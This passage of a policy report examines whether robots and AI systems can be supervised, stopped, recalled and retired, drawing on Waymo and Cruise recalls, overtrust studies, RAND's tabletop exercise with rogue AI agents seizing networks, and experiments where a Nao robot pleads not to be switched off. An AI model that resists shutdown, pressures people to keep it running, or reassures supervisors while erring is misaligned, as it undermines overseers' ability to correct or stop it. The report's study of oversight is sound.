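Newer models have improved a lot, but seeing remains their weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then grouped the questions into sets of four that differed only in minor details, and calculated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. The five best averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

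Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The models also repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. More time to reason helped little with vision. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its consistency by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses across models.

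A robot needs these abilities to tell whether a hand is in front of the drawer or behind it. But the exam is only indirect evidence about robots, because it uses separate questions rather than a continuous view of a room, and it includes only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person on one try, but nobody measured how consistent the people were.

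One finding is encouraging for human supervision. People did best on the exam's vision questions, the kind on which models did worst. A person looking through the robot's camera might therefore catch many of the robot's errors. But this requires someone to be watching, and the robot may not request help.

Software agents are poor at knowing when to ask for help, even in tasks that don't involve vision. *HiL Bench*, from Scale Labs, gives them programming and database tasks with essential information missing and a tool for asking a human. Models solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information at the start, but only 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask. The queue in San Francisco formed because cars asked too often. These agents had the opposite problem, which is harder to spot because a robot that misinterprets its orders without detecting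 the error sends no request for help.

### People who trust the robot too much

The last safeguard may be a person in the room, and that person may defer to the robot. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide people to a meeting room. They then produced artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed its directions, although half had seen it guide badly minutes before. In further small trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

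A robot's apparent job also affects how much people trust it. Serena Booth and colleagues, in *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone did. When the robot posed as a food delivery service, 16 of 21 let it in.

These experiments were small, and a staged fire or a dormitory door is very different from a care home. People in smoke may follow anything that appears to offer a way out. The robots were also far less capable of conversation than current ones, so the results can't show how people treat a robot that explains itself fluently. An explanation might help a nurse spot a mistake, or it might lead her to dismiss a well-founded doubt. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* suggests that people may trust AI more when it has a body, but offers no experiment comparing AI with and without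 one. Many rules on human oversight require a "human in the loop", but this won't help much if that person trusts the robot when it is wrong.

### Kind or degree

So far the evidence shows that supervising general-purpose robots differs from supervising narrow tools in degree, not in kind. The best-documented failure of supervision, the San Francisco power cut, involved cars that do a single job. Software agents without bodies fail to ask for help, models that only look at pictures miscount objects, and people followed a robot through smoke even though it could not hold a conversation. A general-purpose robot combines these weaknesses and leaves less time to deal with them, which could make it much harder to supervise.

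The strongest reason to think a talking robot differs in kind from a caged industrial arm or a chat assistant is that it can influence its own supervisor while it acts. It could reassure a nurse that everything is fine while it was making a mistake, and she would have to judge its words and its movements at once. A caged arm can't reassure her, and she can usually check a chat assistant's answer before anyone acts on it.

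An experiment could settle whether combining speech and movement in one robot makes it harder to supervise. Researchers would equip a mock care home in four ways: with a silent carrying robot, a chat assistant on a tablet, both as separate machines, and one robot that does both jobs. The same nurses would supervise each arrangement with the same workload, while the researchers planted mistakes at known moments. The researchers would then compare the share of mistakes that the nurses failed to correct before they would have caused harm. Suppose that nurses miss 10% with either single machine and 12% with the two side by side, but 25% with the combined robot. The extra 13 points would then come from joining speech and movement in one body rather than from having more to watch.

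The researchers would then add nurses and give them more time. If the combined robot's figure fell to that of the separate machines, the difference would be one of degree, and employers could address it by hiring more staff or slowing the robots. If nurses kept missing the same mistakes however many of them were watching, staffing rules designed for narrow tools would not be enough. To test the effect of breadth, the experiment would also need a second version that compares a robot with one fixed delivery route to one that takes any request.

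Much of what such an experiment needs already exists. The paired scenes in *HazardArena* would supply mistakes that look just like correct actions. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) tests human override, among other things. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) offer free software in *Inspect Robots* that sets up, runs and ends tests of physical robots, and they have used it on six control systems based on leading language models. However, the experiment would have to measure the nurses, while most of these tests measure the robot.

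## Whether machines can be stopped, suspended and recalled

A nurse who notices a care robot making a mistake can press its stop button if she is close enough to reach it. If a bad update causes the same mistake in hundreds of care homes, stopping all the robots or withdrawing them from the whole country may be very hard. Whether anyone can do so depends on who owns the robots, who can access them over a network and which official has the power to give the order.

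### Stopping one machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once, and the machine coasts or drops to rest | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, and then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest, and the power stays on | No, because the machine could start moving again |

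A category 0 stop works even when the robot's software has gone wrong, because the button cuts the power by breaking a circuit. It suits a caged arm, whose brakes clamp the joints when the power goes off, and a wheeled cart, which halts.

Cutting the power suits a two-legged robot much less well. Such a robot stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so without power it falls. A rigid object 1.7 metres tall that starts from a five-degree lean takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor. Its top lands at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* the height, which is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably crumple at the knees and land more gently, but it could still fall on someone nearby, including the person who pressed the stop button.

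Designers of walking robots therefore tend to prefer category 1, in which the robot crouches or sits down before the power goes off. This takes a moment longer and relies on the balancing software, which may be the part that has failed. An attacker who controlled the robot might also be able to block the crouch. A maker can add a separate, much simpler controller that cuts the power if the robot has not crouched or sat down in time, but the robot will then fall. In 2025 engineers were still drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

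If a robot is halfway through lifting a resident, the least bad response may be to lower her slowly onto the bed rather than stop. To do this, the robot needs power, working software and accurate information about where the bed is.

An ordinary stop button also affects only the motors. If the care-home robot's planning model runs in a data centre, it can keep messaging families and ordering supplies after the body stops moving. To stop it completely, the home must also suspend the robot's accounts, which probably means finding another employee who has the password. This problem does come from combining physical and social action, but the maker could fix it fairly easily by connecting the button to both the motors and the accounts.

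### How a driverless car stops

A driverless car's equivalent of an emergency stop is to reach a "minimal risk condition", because it can't simply cut its power at 100 kilometres an hour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles defines this condition in its rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip.

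The process usually has three steps:

1. The car detects that something is wrong, such as a failed sensor or conditions outside its operational design domain. A remote helper can also tell it to stop.
2. It chooses where to stop. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* expects it to move a safe distance out of the traffic lanes where practicable, and to keep driving to a suitable place if it safely can.
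3. It stops, and the company's staff deal with the car and anyone inside. The company has to explain in its permit application who will do what.

The second step can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about six metres at up to roughly 11 kilometres an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

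Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, but in this case it would have been much safer for the car to simply stay where it was. Choosing the safer option required knowing where the woman was, and the car lacked that information. A "stable, stopped" car can also endanger others, as when robotaxis blocked fire crews during the San Francisco power cut. No single rule about stopping is therefore safe everywhere, even for a machine that does only one job.

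The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and said that the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to update their software so they would stay put after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and the freeways

Three years after it suspended Cruise, the DMV used a narrower measure against Waymo. In May 2026, several of Waymo's robotaxis had driven into freeway sections that were closed for construction. Waymo paused its freeway rides, and Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall in June. Freeway rides resumed in late July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

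The problem recurred after the repair. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

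The DMV disagreed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the agency's finding that driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The freeway restriction took effect on 11 November, but the public did not learn of it until the 17th. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) explains that it applied to Waymo's permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing.

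Waymo then went further than California required and paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Rides on city streets continued everywhere, and so did freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

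Two federal recalls followed within days. One concerned cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other concerned intersections where a person is directing traffic, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for the second problem. The closed-lane problem still had no remedy at the end of November.

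### Which powers the regulators used

Three decisions removed the cars from freeways or put them under recall, and each had a different legal basis.

California could restrict Waymo's operations because the company needs a permit. The phrase "imminent hazard" matches a power in rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026. The rules define an imminent hazard as one where a severe injury is substantially likely unless operations stop or shrink before an investigation can finish. The DMV normally has to give a company 30 days' written notice before restricting its permit, but for an imminent hazard it can immediately reduce the fleet, its hours or the types of road it uses, or require a human on board.

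The company can ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime, and to get it lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that the department has given no timetable.

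The recalls fall under federal law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety but does not issue permits for robotaxi services. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it, tell owners and provide a free remedy. A recall does not automatically take a car off the road, so Waymo's cars could keep carrying passengers on city streets without a remedy for the closed-lane defect.

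California could apparently have done more. Its rules allow the DMV to immediately suspend any autonomous vehicle subject to an open federal recall of its driving software. Read literally, this covers every Waymo car in the state, although some of the new rules were taking effect in stages. The DMV took no action against the city service.

Waymo made the third decision, to pause freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, without an order from any state. A company with less to lose, or one that believed its cars were safe, might have kept operating on freeways there with the software that California had judged hazardous.

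Officials can also withdraw robotaxis from a much smaller area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes electronic orders that local emergency officials can issue to keep the cars away from a place such as a burning building. The company must send its fleet an instruction to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of the order, though a car in heavy traffic may take longer to get out. The company must also answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and have staff who can immobilise a car remotely.

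### What a suspension can cost

Taking a machine out of use is safer only if people replace it with something safer, or with nothing. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At that rate, if Waymo's cars were suspended and every passenger travelled the same distance with a human driver instead, there would be 100 injury crashes for every 18 the suspension prevented.

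This is too simple for the freeway pause. The 82% covers all the roads Waymo used, and most of its service runs on city streets, which have more pedestrians and crossing traffic. The saving on freeways might be larger or smaller. Many passengers could also still take a Waymo by a slower route through the city.

A good average can also hide a specific danger. Road workers behind a row of cones have little protection against a car that doesn't recognise the closure, however well it drives at junctions. Deaths are too rare for the existing record to settle how the cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes. Human driving in America results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three over 270 million miles.

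California's definition of an imminent hazard considers what may happen if the cars keep operating, but does not require the DMV to estimate how passengers will travel instead. That is understandable when officials may have to decide in a day, but it gives them a reason to choose the smallest restriction that removes the hazard. Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so the DMV preserved most of any safety benefit the cars bring.

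### Recall by update

A recall traditionally requires owners to drive to a garage, and many never go. An over-the-air update avoids the trip. The maker writes a fix, tests it and adds a digital signature, which lets each machine check that the software is genuine. The machine installs the update when it is idle and reports back to the maker. A careful maker also keeps the old version available in case the new one is worse.

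The maker has to decide how quickly to send the update. Suppose the update contains a new fault that appears once in every 10,000 hours of driving, and each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drives 20 hours a day. If the company first updates 1% of the fleet, those 45 cars will drive 900 hours a day, and the fault will take about 11 days on average to appear. If it updates every car at once, the fault will appear about nine times a day. A gradual release limits the damage from a bad fix, but the other 99% of cars keep the original defect for longer.

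Waymo can at least update every car, since it runs the fleet itself, but an update may not correct the behaviour. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes an earlier recall of robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo said that it had finished sending the corrective software by 17 November 2025. Most of the reported incidents happened after that date, so on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked.

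That doesn't prove that the update made no difference, because the fleet had grown and people may have become more likely to report a robotaxi passing a bus. But the construction-zone recall followed a similar course, with new incursions about three months after freeway rides resumed. A software fix for "recognise closed lanes" is harder to test than a replacement bolt because it has to work on closures that nobody has seen yet, so a recall can be recorded as complete while the danger remains.

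Privately owned machines are harder to update, because the owner may ignore an update or keep the machine offline. In California, a manufacturer must not let a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the available safety updates. The manufacturer must also warn buyers that they can use the self-driving feature only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit.

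A similar rule for home robots would be harsher because a resident who needs a robot to help her out of bed can't take over the task herself, whereas a person may still be able to drive a car without its self-driving feature.

### When the maker has gone

Every recall needs someone to carry it out. The electric-car company Fisker went bankrupt in 2024 while its cars had open recalls. US law requires manufacturers to fix such defects for free, but Fisker at first told owners they would have to pay for labour. It later reversed that decision. Owners set up an association to keep the cars running.

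Whether a robot keeps working after its maker closes depends largely on where its model runs. If the robot needs the maker's servers, every robot stops when nobody pays for them. The whole fleet is then withdrawn, but at a time set by creditors and for reasons unrelated to safety. If the model runs on the robot, the robot keeps working, but the maker can no longer correct its faults. Another engineer may be able to write a fix, but the robot won't install it unless someone still has the maker's signing key.

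Local models cause a milder version of this problem even when the maker is still in business, because a robot that works without a network connection can keep running old software until someone reconnects it.

### Hosted chatbots and downloaded weights

Software without a body can be the easiest kind of AI to withdraw or the hardest. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off for everyone or remove one feature. When an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users too much in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, without having to find or visit any machines.

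By contrast, once a company lets people download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, each downloader has a complete working copy. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving researchers access. Meta could ask websites to remove their copies, but it could not delete the ones on people's computers. Even if a developer publishes a safer version or changes the licence, people who want to keep using the old version mostly can.

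| System | Who can stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its provider's servers | The provider | The effects of messages and actions already sent |
| Downloaded weights on a private computer | The person who has that copy | Every other copy |
| Robot that depends on its maker's servers | The owner or the maker | Other services that use the same model |
| Robot with a local model and a maker that updates it | The owner, or the maker once it connects | Robots that stay offline |
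| Robot running downloaded weights | The owner, or an official who finds it | Every other copy of the model |

How easily a system can be withdrawn depends more on control over the running copies than on whether it has a body. In the table, a hosted chatbot is easier to withdraw than any robot, and downloaded weights are harder. Robots are therefore not consistently easier to withdraw than software, contrary to one of the arguments for relying on existing institutions. A body does help in the last row, since police can impound a robot, but they would have to find each one.

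### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

The hardest case would be stopping many companies' machines at once during an attack. In 2025, RAND researchers ran four two-hour exercises simulating such an attack, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. They played members of the National Security Council committee that advises the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

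In the first round, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to recommend a response, decide whom to suspect and try to prevent further attacks. The second round took place a week later. Investigators had found that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

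The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

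In all four exercises the players wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines but could not. They didn't know which machines were in use across the country or which were vulnerable, and they had no established way to get the companies that build and run the machines to act together at short notice. Many of the robots might have come from abroad, so foreign companies would also have had to cooperate.

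The players also had doubts about building a shutdown switch into every machine in advance, and in two exercises they raised concerns about security and civil rights. A software switch might fail if an attacker already controlled the software, so some players thought the switch would have to be a physical part of the machine. The players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy suspect machines, since people might smash equipment that the country needed.

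These exercises are mainly useful as evidence about preparation. Experienced officials looked for a selective way to stop machines and couldn't find one. RAND's researchers wrote the scenario to be a crisis, so the exercises can't show how likely such an attack is, and nobody tested whether a real shutdown would work.

Unlike them, California had, at least for robotaxis, a permit that the DMV could restrict and a single firm that could send instructions to every car.

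### Withdrawing one ability and keeping the rest

The freeway restriction is the clearest case so far of officials removing one of a machine's abilities while leaving the others in use. It was practical partly because Waymo's cars could identify freeways from their maps. If the DMV had ordered the cars only to stay out of construction zones, compliance would have depended on their ability to recognise closed lanes, which was the ability that had failed.

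The same reasoning applies to the care-home robot. If it drops things, the maker can limit the load on its arms. If it brings residents the wrong pills, the home can lock the medicine cupboard. These limits don't depend on the robot understanding them. But if the robot gives bad advice about medicines, an instruction to avoid the subject works only if the model recognises every way a resident might raise it. Staff can turn off the robot's speech entirely, but they can't reliably remove one topic.

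Some faults would affect everything a robot does. A care-home robot that confuses two residents might lift the wrong person, tell her someone else's news and message the wrong family. Its owner would have to withdraw the whole machine and lose the work it does well, perhaps against the wishes of people who have come to rely on it. If a delivery cart had the same fault, withdrawing it would stop only deliveries.

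This suggests that partial withdrawal is harder for machines with a broad operational reach, but the evidence is limited. The best-documented cases involve cars, which serve one purpose, and two companies that controlled their own fleets. Nobody has yet had to recall a widely used general-purpose robot.

Better records could settle whether machines can be stopped, suspended and recalled. For each order to disable an ability, a regulator would need to know how many machines complied, how long they took and whether the fault returned. Suppose a maker orders 1,000 robots to stop lifting people. Within an hour, 950 confirm, 40 are offline, and the other ten are running software their owners have altered. The order is 95% effective within an hour and may never exceed 99%, because the altered robots may never comply. A regulator could get these figures from an unannounced drill, without waiting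 for an accident.

It would be most useful to know how often makers could fix a fault by disabling only one ability. If makers of delivery carts could do this for 18 faults out of 20, but makers of robots that talk and lift could do it for only six, then having more abilities would be making robots harder to withdraw, as well as more expensive. If both could do it for about 18, the remaining difficulty would mostly be finding and reaching the machines, and a register of robots and a permit system like California's could deal with much of that.

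## Whether a system can be retired once people depend on it

A register and a permit system would help officials find robots and order them out of use, but by then people may depend on them. A care home resident may think of the robot as a friend and beg the staff to keep it. The home may also have let its night carers go because the robot does their work. Emotional attachment and practical dependence don't always occur together. A warehouse built around a conveyor belt can't easily run without it, even though few people feel attached to it.

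### A robot that asks to stay on

Some people hesitate to switch off a robot they met ten minutes earlier. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, plan a week of activities and play a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter in another room secretly chose Nao's replies. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others.

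A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao responded to 43 of them with "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again. It stayed silent with the other 42.

| | Nao pleaded | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 42 |
| Left it on | 13 (30%) | 1 (2%) |
| Average hesitation of those who switched it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

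Nao's friendliness had no clear effect on whether people left it on. Those who heard the plea hesitated longer after the businesslike conversation (14.4 seconds) than after the friendly one (6.2 seconds), perhaps because the plea was so unexpected. But hesitation varied widely in the businesslike group, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference. Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Other reasons were less sentimental, such as a fear of doing something wrong.

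Most people who heard the plea still switched the robot off, even though they had no particular reason to. A nurse who sees a robot hurting someone has a much stronger reason, but she may have worked beside it for a year and might hesitate. Even a short delay can matter, since a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about 2.7 metres in the extra 5.3 seconds.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, used a setting closer to a workplace. They told 106 students in advance to switch off the robot Nao once they had finished a task. As each student was about to do so, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) refused or didn't know what to do. This share did not differ significantly between students who had supervised the robot and those who had worked as its equal.

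The figure is close to the earlier 30%, but the experiment had no comparison group in which Nao stayed silent, so we can't tell how many students held back because of the plea. All 35 switched Nao off after the experimenter assured them this would not harm it. Reassurance from a manager might therefore be enough to overcome this kind of reluctance. In an older experiment that Őrsi and colleagues describe, every participant switched off a robot even though the experimenters had told them this would erase its memory and personality. They hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been clever and agreeable.

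A maker could leave out such pleas, or let owners switch off a robot's emotional mode, as China has proposed. But a robot doesn't need to speak for its shutdown to seem like a death. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws beside an industrial arm that moved as if it were watching them, then asked them to turn it off. When all the motors cut out at once, most students saw the robot as having "died". When the arm slowly folded up first, most said it had gone to sleep. Engineers choose between an immediate and a gradual stop for physical safety, but the choice may also affect how comfortable people are turning a robot off. The experiment did not measure whether it makes them quicker to do so.

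### What physical presence adds

If people became attached mainly to bodies, robots would be much harder to retire than chatbots. Most experiments have tested only whether people respond differently to a robot in the room than to one on a screen. *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* (Liang and Nejat, 2022) pooled 14 such experiments and measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

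Overall, people who met the robot in person scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who saw it on a screen. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who met the robot would score higher than about 78% of those who saw it on a screen.

| Outcome | Experiments | *g* in favour of the robot in the room | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 14 | 0.76 | 0.37 to 1.15 |
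| Perceptions and attitudes, such as trust and liking | 8 | 0.65 | 0.10 to 1.20 |
| Efficacy, such as task performance and compliance | 12 | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.24 |
| Enjoyment | 5 | 1.95 | −1.41 to 5.31 |

The figure for enjoyment is too uncertain to be useful. The overall figure may also be too high, because the analysis found signs that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished (publication bias). Results varied so much between experiments that an average is of little use for judging any particular robot.

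Other reviews found smaller differences. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) found that robots improved learning by 0.75 standard deviations compared with no training, but by only 0.20 compared with tablets and other virtual interfaces. *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children’s Social and Emotional Development* put the benefit at 0.33 for physical robots and 0.23 for virtual ones, but the difference was not statistically significant and only eight results came from virtual robots. An older review, *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), found that 63.1% of results favoured a physical body and 6.1% went against it, but this count does not measure the size of the benefits.

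The evidence on persuasion is mixed. In one experiment that Liang and Nejat included, people were more willing to throw books into a rubbish bin when the robot asking them was in the room. In another, with 7,685 people in a shopping mall, a robot's presence made people more responsive but not more compliant. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* tested how long people would continue a visual search task when a coach urged them to keep practising. They complied with a robot for up to 11 minutes, though they complied less than with a human coach. Whether the robot was in the room or on live video made little difference.

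A robot's presence therefore probably gives it somewhat more influence in a short encounter. These experiments don't show whether people miss it more after living with it for a year.

### The closure of the company behind Moxie

When the American company Embodied failed, many families had to part with Moxie, a robot it sold to help children practise social skills such as taking turns. Moxie was blue and about 30 centimetres tall, with large green eyes and a boy's voice. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moxie had taken part in over 4 million conversations since 2020 and reached tens of thousands of American families.

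Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported on 10 December that Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, was closing. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* attributed the closure to a lead investor's last-minute withdrawal. Moxie relied on the company's servers, so it would lose all its interactive and learning functions, probably within days, though the company could not give an exact date.

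Families learned that warranties, repairs and customer support would end and that they would not get refunds, though if somebody bought Embodied or its assets, the company would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Parents who had borrowed the money had to contact their lenders about the remaining payments. The terms of service let Embodied end the service at any time without notice. The company provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. Some children appeared in online videos sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

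The company had told customers that nobody could reproduce its cloud services locally. It later released OpenMoxie, an open-source project that lets owners run a substitute server on their own computers. Yang and colleagues call this damage control, because the release came at the last minute, required technical skill and offered little support. That may be harsh on a company that had run out of money, but the case shows why a maker should prepare such a project, and test it with ordinary families, while it can still pay its engineers.

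Yang's team also showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked who was responsible. They named the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly divided on whether such a service should have to continue after its maker closes. Some opponents thought this commercially unrealistic, and others worried about prolonging an unhealthy dependency. The sample was small, but this much opposition is striking because the video probably increased sympathy for the children.

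### GPT-4o and the protest against its withdrawal

People can also become attached to software without a body. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users after many of them objected. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had needed more time to move their work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". On 29 January 2026 it gave 15 days' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Even that share is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

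In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts and sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Other reasons included GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%). Each post could count towards two reasons.

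*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed fewer posts, 1,482, and found signs of emotional attachment in 27%. About 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. One person described GPT-4o as "my partner in my creative business". Both analyses cover people who joined a protest, so they can't show how common such feelings were among all ChatGPT users.

The first protest helped delay GPT-4o's removal by 190 days. Such a delay is a problem if users' attachment to the model is one of its faults. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back partly because people liked its warmth, but according to Wu, the company also named less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is itself a safety concern, because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement.

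OpenAI eventually retired the model, although protest posts peaked around that time. The company could tolerate annoying a small share of its users. A care home might find it harder to retire a robot that most of its residents and their families wanted to keep.

### When the work depends on the machine

An organisation can come to depend on a machine even if nobody likes it. Managers hire fewer people, employees lose practice, and other work comes to depend on the machine's routine. OpenAI recognised a mild form of this among its business and education customers. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives limited time to adapt to organisations whose workflows rely on an older model.

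Warehouse operators have had this problem with robots that don't converse. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and let Kiva's contracts with other companies run out. One customer, Quiet Logistics, had organised its warehouses around Kiva's robots and could not find a suitable replacement, so it developed its own robots and founded Locus Robotics to make them.

Doctors who use AI may quickly become less skilled at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors detect growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations. In the following three months, they found them in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. Because the study was observational, something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may explain part of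 the fall.

The evidence from care homes is more reassuring. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that adopting robots led Japanese nursing homes to employ more carers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. A home that has kept its staff can probably manage without its robots. Liang and Nejat describe a hospital where a robot led exercises and singing for older people with dementia, and only a quarter of the health professionals said it reduced their workload. But these machines did much less than the imagined care-home robot would.

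Suppose robots do 20 hours of work a day in a care home that no longer employs people to do it. That is 140 hours a week, the work of almost four full-time carers. If the home needs eight weeks to hire and train them but gets only two weeks' notice, roughly what GPT-4o's users got, it will be short of 6 × 140 = 840 hours of care. If the robots stop without notice, it will be short of 1,120 hours.

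Before it can safely remove the robots, the home needs more than extra staff:

| What the home needs | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|
| Enough carers for each shift, including nights | Residents wait for help to reach the toilet, or try to go alone and fall |
| Recent practice at the robot's tasks | A carer who has only watched the robot lift people injures a resident or her own back |
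| Records that people can read without the robot | Nobody knows that a resident needs thickened drinks because she chokes on thin ones |
| Working hoists, call buttons and medicine trolleys | Carers have the time to help but not the equipment |
| Access to the robot's accounts | Pill orders stop, or continue after a doctor has changed the prescription |
| A plan for telling residents | Someone with dementia keeps looking for the robot and becomes distressed |

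The home could test these arrangements by doing without the robots for a weekend every few months, keeping one ready in case of trouble. If the staff can't cope, the manager can fix the problem before a recall or a bankruptcy takes the robots away.

### Does the body add to dependence?

People became attached to GPT-4o even though it had no body, and Kiva's customers became dependent on machines that could not hold a conversation. People could become both attached to and dependent on a general-purpose robot, but the combination alone wouldn't make either problem worse.

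Practical dependence on an AI system does seem harder to end when the system has a body. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, its users could switch to a newer model the same day, even if they liked it less. A care home that loses the robot that lifts its residents has to hire people or wait for another machine, which may not fit its bathrooms.
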